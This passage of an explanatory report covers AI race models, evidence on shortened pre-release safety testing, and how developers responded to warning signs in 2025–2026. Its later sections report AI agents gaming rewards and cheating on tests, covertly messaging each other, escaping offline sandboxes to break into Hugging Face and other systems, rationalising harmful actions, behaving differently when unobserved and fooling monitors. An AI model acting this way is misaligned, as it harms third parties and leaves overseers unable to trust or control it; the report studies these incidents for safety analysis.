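
d < (1 − f)·v.

The laggard gambles when the risk of disaster is small compared with what it expects to lose by waiting. It expects to lose more if it hates its rival, thinks it will be beaten or fears that the rival will cause a disaster. Catching up reduces the expected loss, because a state that has drawn level has a fair chance of winning later with a safer version. A level race is therefore safer than one with a gap if enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough for a gamble to succeed. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a gap is safer when the rivals are only moderately hostile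 or the laggard is too weak to win by cutting corners, because the laggard then waits until it has caught up before gambling.

The model by Stafford and colleagues differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because the follower sometimes overtakes the leader and uses the technology. When capabilities are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the threat of being overtaken limits the leader's safety effort, but the follower never overtakes. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent resembles the follower in Stafford and colleagues' model, since it accepts a hasty alignment fix. An American lead long enough to allow caution at home could make a rival like this more reckless.

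Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with e = 0.3, launching the most powerful version available can cause a disaster. If the risk is above about 20%, neither state launches that version at any stage. Between about 17% and 20%, they launch it only if the laggard draws level, and below about 17% both launch it immediately. A research advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to launch a version they had previously avoided. Once both states are launching it, further advances make the race safer. These percentages depend on the other numbers chosen for the example, but the effect applies to partial alignment methods, which might make a nervous developer willing to launch.

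### Whether a bigger catastrophe deters anyone

One might expect a sufficiently terrible risk to stop the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't, because the leader and the follower would both suffer the catastrophe. Suppose that launching AGI costs I, that the AGI is aligned with probability π, and that an aligned AGI is worth V to whoever launches it and nothing to the rival. A misaligned one costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are

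leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels in the comparison. Leading is better than following whenever V > I/π, however large D is. Launching is better than nobody launching only when V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range of V between these two thresholds the "suicide region", which widens as D grows.

With I = 1, π = 0.9 and D = 50, a player prefers leading to following once V exceeds 1.1, but a launch is worthwhile in itself only when V exceeds 6.7. If V is 5, launching has an expected value of −1.5 and letting the rival launch has an expected value of −5, so the player launches even though it would prefer that nobody did. Raising D to 500 raises the threshold for a worthwhile launch to 57 but leaves the threshold for preferring to lead at 1.1.

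The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to launch if the player waits. Suppose instead that the rival launches with probability q, and that both players get 0 if it doesn't. In the example with D = 50, waiting is now worth −5q, so launching is better only if q is above 0.3. With D = 500, q has to be above 0.93. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters if the rival might hold back, and the larger the catastrophe, the more certain the player has to be that the rival will launch before launching is the better choice. Tan justifies assuming this certainty by looking only at the last stage of a race, when the rival's acceleration is already the default, but whether the rival will accelerate is the point in dispute at earlier stages.

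Tan makes an exception for a leader that can verify that its rival cannot launch for a long time. This leader can go back to weighing costs and benefits and take more time for safety. As the rival gets closer to being able to launch, the pressure returns, and verification may then set off a final sprint. In this account, a long lead encourages caution, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but only while the leader is sure that its lead is long.

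The catastrophe term D also no longer cancels out if the players think they differ in competence. A player that believes its own AGI would be aligned with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8 has an extra incentive of 0.1 × D to go first. With D = 50, this "saviour premium" is 5, which is enough to make launching preferable even if the AGI had no other value. Greater fear of catastrophe then speeds up the race. Kokotajlo and his co-authors similarly guess in *AI 2040* that the heads of the leading AI companies go ahead perhaps because each considers himself the lesser evil. If a player believed its rival was more careful, the same term would be a reason to let the rival win.

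Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, come to a more hopeful conclusion about large losses. They consider two states that each choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, and pausing, with no risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs C to both, and C can be greater than 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − a, where a is the size of the winner's advantage. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's chance of winning, and the improvement is larger when luck matters less. If the rival pauses, a state prefers to pause as well when

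0.15 × (1 + C) ≥ a × p × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)).

Here p is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ is the amount of luck in the race. The left side is the extra danger from racing, and the right side is what the state would gain by getting ahead. If the rival races, the right side rises to 0.85 × a × p × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1), so the state would have to fear catastrophe more to pause. The table gives the lowest value of C at which a state would pause.

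| Situation | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level race, winner takes all (a = 1), little luck (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with more luck (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level race, little luck, smaller prize (a = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with a lead of 0.2 (a = 1, σ = 0.1) | Any | 1.4 |
| Follower 0.2 behind (a = 1, σ = 0.1) | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, if C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the result depends on whether the states trust each other. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust. If C is above 8.9, both pause without needing assurance, and if it is below 1.6, both race. But if C = 2 and one state is 0.2 ahead, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, while the follower races to catch up.

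Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues because their models involve different choices. A player in Tan's model decides who will launch a dangerous system, while a player in Roussel and colleagues' model decides how dangerous its own system will be. A state that pauses there can still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. "Pausing" is therefore closer to slow and perfectly safe development than to a ban. It looks more attractive than a ban would, since a ban gives up the benefits of superintelligence as well as its dangers.

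Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is rising, so the world may be moving towards the conditions for a pause. They cite expert statements, new government safety institutes and opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is better evidence of the public's fears than of the value of C that a president would use when deciding whether to let China get ahead. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a prohibition, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

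### How much of a lead a company would give up

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader gains nothing from a margin larger than it needs to win, so it gives up its whole lead for safety. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity between the teams of e = 0.8, it chooses a safety level of 0.25, which is more than its lead because the follower also takes a few precautions. If the follower took none, the leader could still choose 0.2 and tie.

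People who follow the industry expect less. Qubit reported that when Kokotajlo asked for a show of hands, the typical answer was that a company would give up about one month of a three-month lead. His group is more pessimistic in *AI 2040*. It does not expect the winner to slow down alone, but it gives Plan C odds of 10–20%, so it does not rule this out.

In the models, a company might keep two months of a three-month lead for several reasons. If luck affects the result, extra distance from the rival still improves the leader's odds. A company that can't see its rivals' secret models may also doubt that its lead is three months. A company could have either reason and still care about safety. But it may also keep the time because it earns money by staying ahead or doesn't believe that a month of extra work would make its model safer, and in those cases a longer lead might change little. The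 survey answer covers the expected behaviour but doesn't distinguish between these motives.

### What the models leave out

Players in these models generally know how dangerous each choice is, whereas the committee in *AI 2027* argues about it. A leader that considers the danger negligible has no reason to use its lead for safety, however long the lead is. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the cost of catastrophe as an objective fact, and suggest that future models should let each state have its own beliefs about that cost and about what the other side believes.

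Most of the models also omit penalties that fall on the reckless developer alone. Tan considers one in detail, a deposit that a developer must hand over before launching and would forfeit if it launched without an independent safety certificate. Because the rival doesn't pay it, the deposit doesn't cancel out. In the example with D = 50, a deposit of 20 would raise the threshold for launching from 1.1 to 3.3, and one of 100 would make the developer as cautious as society would want. As Tan admits, nobody could post a deposit twice the size of a global catastrophe, so the method suits smaller disasters better. Tan also proposes sharing the prize, but in the same example the follower's share would have to be about 45% to have the same effect as the deposit of 100.

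Public pressure could work like a deposit if voters, customers or courts punished the company that cut corners and spared its competitors. But it acts on the people inside a government or company, and these models treat each government or company as a single player. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president also has to win elections, which may favour policies that bring quick results. In *AI 2027*, public pressure helps to reverse the vote, although the lead over China is the same in both endings.

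The models include little learning during the race. In those by Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Roussel and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, states learn, but only how to use the technology more safely. No team or state discovers partway through that its own system may be working against it. In the scenarios, such a discovery is a developer's best reason to slow down.

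All the models also assume that more precaution makes an AI safer in a predictable way. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, each extra unit of safety effort removes the same amount of risk, and full effort removes all of it. This leaves out cases where alignment is too hard or too easy for a few extra months to matter. The formula Δ/e describes how much safety effort a leader makes, and whether that effort prevents misalignment is a separate technical question.

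## Evidence that competition shortened safety testing, 2023–2026

In most of the models, a developer with a close rival takes fewer precautions. One precaution is safety testing, whose length outsiders can sometimes measure in days. Staff and outside experts check a new AI system for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, and try to provoke harmful behaviour. There is good evidence that some of these tests were short, but much less evidence that competition was the reason.

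### From Bing to GPT-4o

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, a day after Google announced its own, Bard. Rivalry clearly affected the timing, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in Google's own advertisement, and Bing's chatbot insulted and threatened some users until Microsoft limited the length of conversations. But both products were new, so their testing can't be compared with that of earlier versions to see whether it was shortened.

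OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, became the usual standard of comparison, and according to press reports it was tested for six months. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, a document on its safety, that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, but did not state how long any of them had access. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the six-month figure and other published ones with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. Six months probably covers all the safety work on GPT-4, whereas later reports often give the number of days particular testers had.

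GPT-4's testing began before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off the commercial race. Competition may have shortened later tests, but OpenAI also had less practice at such testing in 2022, and early attempts usually take longer.

GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, is an early case in which people blamed a deadline for hurried tests. In a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal, three unnamed people said that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressed to hurry through a new testing protocol, meant to prevent catastrophic harm, to meet a May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had already chosen. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*, the testing took a single week, and a member of OpenAI's preparedness team conceded that the timing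 was "squeezed". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but, according to Windows Central, admitted that the launch was stressful.

Outside experts tested versions of GPT-4o from early March, about ten weeks before launch, but testing under the protocol for the worst harms was squeezed into one week. Staff blamed the launch date for the rush. The main sign that a rival influenced that date is that Google's annual developer conference opened the day after the launch.

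### Months or days in 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate its models, compared with months for GPT-4. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests and fewer resources. One current tester called the change reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that sources attributed the change to OpenAI's desire to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

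This is the most direct testimony that competition shortened a test, but all of it is anonymous. The people who run tests also know more about how much time they had than about why managers chose the date.

The report concerned OpenAI's o3 model, but at least one tester had longer access, according to other records. METR's work on o3 and a smaller related model took 15 days according to OpenAI's system card and three weeks according to METR. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said the longest continuous access any outside organisation had to o3 before release was more than two weeks. The accounts are compatible, because the survey asked only about the longest period and other testers may have had only days.

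Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model card, which reports the safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. The delay doesn't show that testing was short, but it kept outsiders from checking the tests while people were using the model. Google also told the Future of Life Institute, for its November 2025 index, that one outside tester had three to five weeks with the model before deployment. The index lists a preview version from 6 May, so this tester probably had it after the public had been using an earlier version for weeks.

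xAI, a company under much the same competitive pressure, reported in the July survey that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. By November, it was reporting more than five weeks of outside access to its newer model, Grok 4, the longest period in the index. It did not name the testers, so nobody can confirm the figure. If it is right, competition leaves a company more room for testing than the OpenAI case suggests.

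### How long outside testers had

The figures collected by miclchen allow a rough comparison over time, though many models have no published testing period. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
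| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The time outside evaluators had to test models did not decline steadily after 2024. METR's time with OpenAI's models increased from six days to three weeks during a year of intense competition, then fell to two weeks. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, but the American government's testing centre had a one-week window for each.

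Testing periods are still shorter than experts recommend. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. GPT-5 came closest, since METR received a first version exactly four weeks before release. Anthropic described its arrangement with testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

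Lack of time may have left a question about Claude Opus 4.6 unanswered. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch on 5 February. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken a significant amount of time. This is stronger evidence of the effect of a short testing window than any count of days, but it doesn't show why Anthropic chose that launch date.

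The evidence for the rest of 2026 is mixed. OpenAI wrote that before the general release of GPT-5.6 in July it had put the models through its "most extensive evaluation period yet", using both people and automated systems to look for weaknesses, though "extensive" may refer to the amount of testing rather than its length. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only non-American government body to test Anthropic's Mythos model in April, and published its findings six days after the announcement. In September, Anthropic left AISI out of the tests before the release of Mythos 5.1. This was the first such omission for an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped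 UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cautions that this may have been a single decision rather than a change of policy. The omission shows how little a voluntary system guarantees, but it is not evidence that competition influenced the decision.

More days of testing would also not have removed the main difficulty METR (2026) described when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated so often that its score depended on how METR counted the cheating. If cheating counted as failure, the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours. If it counted as success, the figure was over 270 hours, and METR trusted neither number. METR also thinks outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, and tests before release do not give them that access.

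METR published its findings under a confidentiality agreement that required approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams. It says it changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block those that relied on private information. Evaluators who felt rushed might therefore be unable to explain why.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both take their rivals' behaviour into account in their safety policies. In April 2025, four days after the press reports about o3, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires before it releases a dangerous model. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the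 risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Its conditions do limit OpenAI, and the promised announcement would at least make any use of it visible. But the limit on overall risk becomes easier to meet once a rival has released something dangerous, because one more such system adds less risk. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, the clause also ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of its least careful competitor. On that reading, a company that would normally insist on safeguards worth 8 out of 10 could go down to 4 if a rival released a similar model with 3. The clause may not last, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting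 the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the version of 24 February 2026 replaced this promise, mainly for competitive reasons. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

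In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

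The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Roughly, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or if it doubles the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
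- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The first commitment resembles the leader's behaviour in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader takes only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. But a company that cannot see its rivals' secret models will seldom have clear evidence that it is far ahead. In a close race between developers that doubt one another's safety, neither commitment applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and that its board and a separate trust must approve a decision that depends heavily on comparisons with rivals' risks.

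Anthropic's explanation is better evidence about motives than the press reports, because the company itself gives rivals as the reason. But the explanation concerns a promise and doesn't show that any test became shorter. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so expected competition was enough to change the policy. A company may also prefer an explanation that puts the responsibility on others. The old promise also had practical problems, since Anthropic concedes in the policy that the threshold for automated research has been hard to define.

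The cases differ a lot in how directly they point to competition.

| Date | Claim | Who makes it | Company's position | Evidence that competition was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Microsoft and Google hurried out chatbots | A named executive, on the rivalry | Microsoft limited conversations after the launch | Direct for the launch, none for the length of testing |
| May 2024 | One week for GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic harm | Three unnamed people, and a company representative | Stressful, but no corners cut | Indirect: a fixed launch date |
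| March–April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card came three weeks late | Publication dates | The release was experimental | None |
| April 2025 | Days for testing o3 | Eight unnamed people | Over two weeks for one outside tester | Direct, but from unnamed people |
| April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust safeguards after a rival's release | Company document | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully | Direct, but conditional |
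| February 2026 | Three working days for AISI on Claude Opus 4.6 | Company document | Anthropic published the figure | None |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Company document and an executive | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Direct, but about a pledge |
| September 2026 | No early access to Mythos 5.1 for AISI | Press reports | Not known | None |

### Other reasons for shorter tests

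The number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of effort. In a hypothetical case where five people test one model for 60 days and thirty people test the next for ten, both models get 300 person-days of work. Automated tests make days an even worse measure, since a company can run thousands of them overnight. OpenAI's framework describes using tests that can keep up with more frequent model updates, which sometimes don't involve a major new training run. It combines these with slower examinations by experts. But some testing can't be compressed in this way. Apollo needed to invent new experiments, and the results of one experiment often determine the next.

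A small update may also need less testing than a new model. METR had GPT-5 for three weeks and its later coding variant for two, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out only ten weeks after Opus 4.5. But this explanation does not fit OpenAI's earlier o1-preview, which METR had for six days even though it was a new kind of model, trained to reason at length.

A third possibility is that testing got faster because testers gained experience. They can reuse tasks built for previous models, which may be how AISI reported on Mythos so quickly. Companies also learn which tests are worth running. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over deeper testing. A critic could call this a weaker rule, though Anthropic could reply that it produced better tests. METR's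 trouble with cheating suggests that experience saves less time as models become harder to interpret.

Even a company with no competitors would have a financial reason to shorten safety testing. Testing requires staff and computing power, and although the company's customers would have nowhere else to go, a finished model earns nothing until it is released. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and the available evidence is rarely enough to separate the two.

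Better data could show whether testing periods shortened because of automation, smaller updates or competition. For every release, companies would have to publish the hours and computing power they spent on testing, how much the model had changed, which planned tests they dropped, and when they set the launch date. If automation explains the shorter periods, the amount of testing should hold steady while the number of days falls. If smaller updates explain them, major new models should still get long tests. If competition explains them, testing should shrink when a rival launches or is about to launch, even for models that have changed equally. Internal messages about why a launch date moved would be stronger evidence, since companies often plan launches around the same conferences and seasons for ordinary marketing reasons.

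### Whether a short test let a harmful model through

Nobody has publicly established that a model caused serious harm that longer safety testing would have prevented. The closest claim is in a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself that April after long conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the company squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into a week to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Even if the testing was rushed, more time would probably not have revealed how the model treated a distressed teenager over months, because the tests were meant to detect catastrophic dangers such as help with weapons.

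An update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025, is a clearer case of failed testing. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had no specific test for flattery, and that it released the update because other measurements and users' reactions looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was off. Longer testing might not have helped unless OpenAI had also tested for flattery or given the testers' doubts more weight.

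The lack of a proven case is weak reassurance, because proving one would require knowing what a longer test would have found. Companies also fix many faults after release. That delay does little harm when the fault is flattery, but it could do far more if a model were hiding its aims.

In a scenario like *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain never releases Agent-4 to the public, the start of internal deployment matters more than the public launch date. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, outside safety tests of GPT-5 ended after broad internal deployment, while xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai reported finishing theirs before internal deployment. A company could therefore give testers the full 20 business days before a public launch while its own staff already relied on the model for their research.

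## How developers responded to warning signs in 2025 and 2026

The fourth link is the decision to keep using a model despite warning signs. In *AI 2027*, that decision passes by a 6–4 vote. Real developers have made several comparable choices. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had broken into real computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work for some weeks and then resumed most of it, and both continued to release new models.

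### Warning signs before July 2026

Most of the earlier signs concerned reward hacking, which means earning a training reward without doing the task as intended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, tended to do this. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company did not detect the tendency until late in training and has been building monitoring tools since.

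In February 2026, Anthropic caught a similar problem sooner. Mythos Preview, a model still in training, was writing notes to a reviewer whom nobody had mentioned and earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training tasks. Developers therefore do sometimes act on weak, private warning signs like these, at least when doing so sets training back only three days.

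By the spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained a model on its own written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. Some faulty tasks stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms, as some of OpenBrain's researchers do in *AI 2027*.

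Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model kept looking for ways around restrictions where previous systems had tended to stop, according to IT Brief New Zealand. OpenAI told it to report some results only on an internal channel, but the model posted them on a public site, following the instructions for the benchmark it was working on. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and later resumed some of it.

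### How OpenAI missed the signs before the Hugging Face attack

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it did not plan to release. Many of the agents running on them were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. An internal team noticed an agent doing this in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about the messages, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

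The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the affected service and restarted its cybersecurity tests, but by 8 July the agents were online again. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, mainly to find answers to their test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, about seven weeks after the first sighting, and disclosed its own part in the attack on 21 July.

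OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains part of the delay. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the agents' message board or what it meant, although the internal team had seen an agent using it in May. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

OpenAI carried on after warning signs, but for a different reason than OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's committee has the evidence and argues about it, whereas at OpenAI the evidence never reached the people who could have put it together. Neither published account mentions anyone keeping the tests running for fear of a competitor.

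Competition may have mattered earlier, by leaving less time and computing power for monitoring. OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company in a hurry might well avoid using that much, though OpenAI could also have overlooked the gap.

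### The August pause and the release of Astra

OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that had driven the attack. It stopped research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then resumed it in stages under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. If that hold began when OpenAI traced the attack on 20 July, it lasted less than six weeks.

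OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced a separate delay for its next model, Astra, which had not taken part in the attack. Tests suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, and suggested that no leading developer had previously made such a commitment over cyber risk. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards sufficient.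 It began releasing the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. OpenAI had built the model with its largest training run to date, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI had some evidence that Astra was safer. In a simulation of the July incident, it gave models very hard or impossible tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had played a smaller part in the real attack, tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. But the test copied an incident that OpenAI already understood, so a good result is weaker evidence about situations nobody has anticipated.

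### Anthropic's second explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An outside partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly left the connection open. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had kept writing that the targets were simulated.

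Two weeks later, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its existing safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by that date.

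In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew its first explanation and called the behaviour misalignment. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. Mythos 5 was the worst case. When researchers replayed parts of its run and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Studies of its internal activity gave weak evidence that it was sometimes less sure that it was in a simulation than it claimed.

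These signs resemble those that OpenBrain's committee argues about, but Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination and no attempt to evade oversight. At the end of August, partners still had access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards while Anthropic was writing rules for how they should use it.

Anthropic tried to find the cause as well as contain the behaviour. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to a greater degree than before the training. Flawed training tasks are a plausible cause, though Anthropic says they are not the only one.

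Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's slanted reasoning. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply outside a simulation. One of its new monitors would have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

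### From the September pause to December

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again less than three weeks after releasing Astra. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause became public on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. In one case, agents had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. OpenAI said it would not restart until it was "confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

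OpenAI resumed frontier model training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. It had blocked internet access for the training and used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, then repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet while hiding its activity from the company's monitors.

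This pause lasted 11 days and covered internal use of the company's most advanced models as well as their training. It is the closest real counterpart to the halt that worried researchers ask for in *AI 2027*. Outsiders had not confirmed that the problems were gone. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

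OpenAI also withheld a finished model. Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had postponed the model to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. It had already released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the shelved model, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned.

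Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. They described unreleased models that were better at mathematics, science and AI research but harder to control in internal tests. The companies were debating whether to keep future models in-house or stop training more advanced ones. Keeping a dangerous model in-house would protect the public from misuse, but Anthropic told Axios that this does not remove the risk, and OpenBrain's disaster starts with a model used only internally.

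Anthropic then announced the longest delay of the year. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would postpone pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

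### Calls for a slowdown that binds everyone

After the summer's incidents, more than 1,000 people in the technology industry signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its staff signed. Anthropic said it was already choosing safety over speed in its own work, but that a slowdown across the field would need rules that others could verify.

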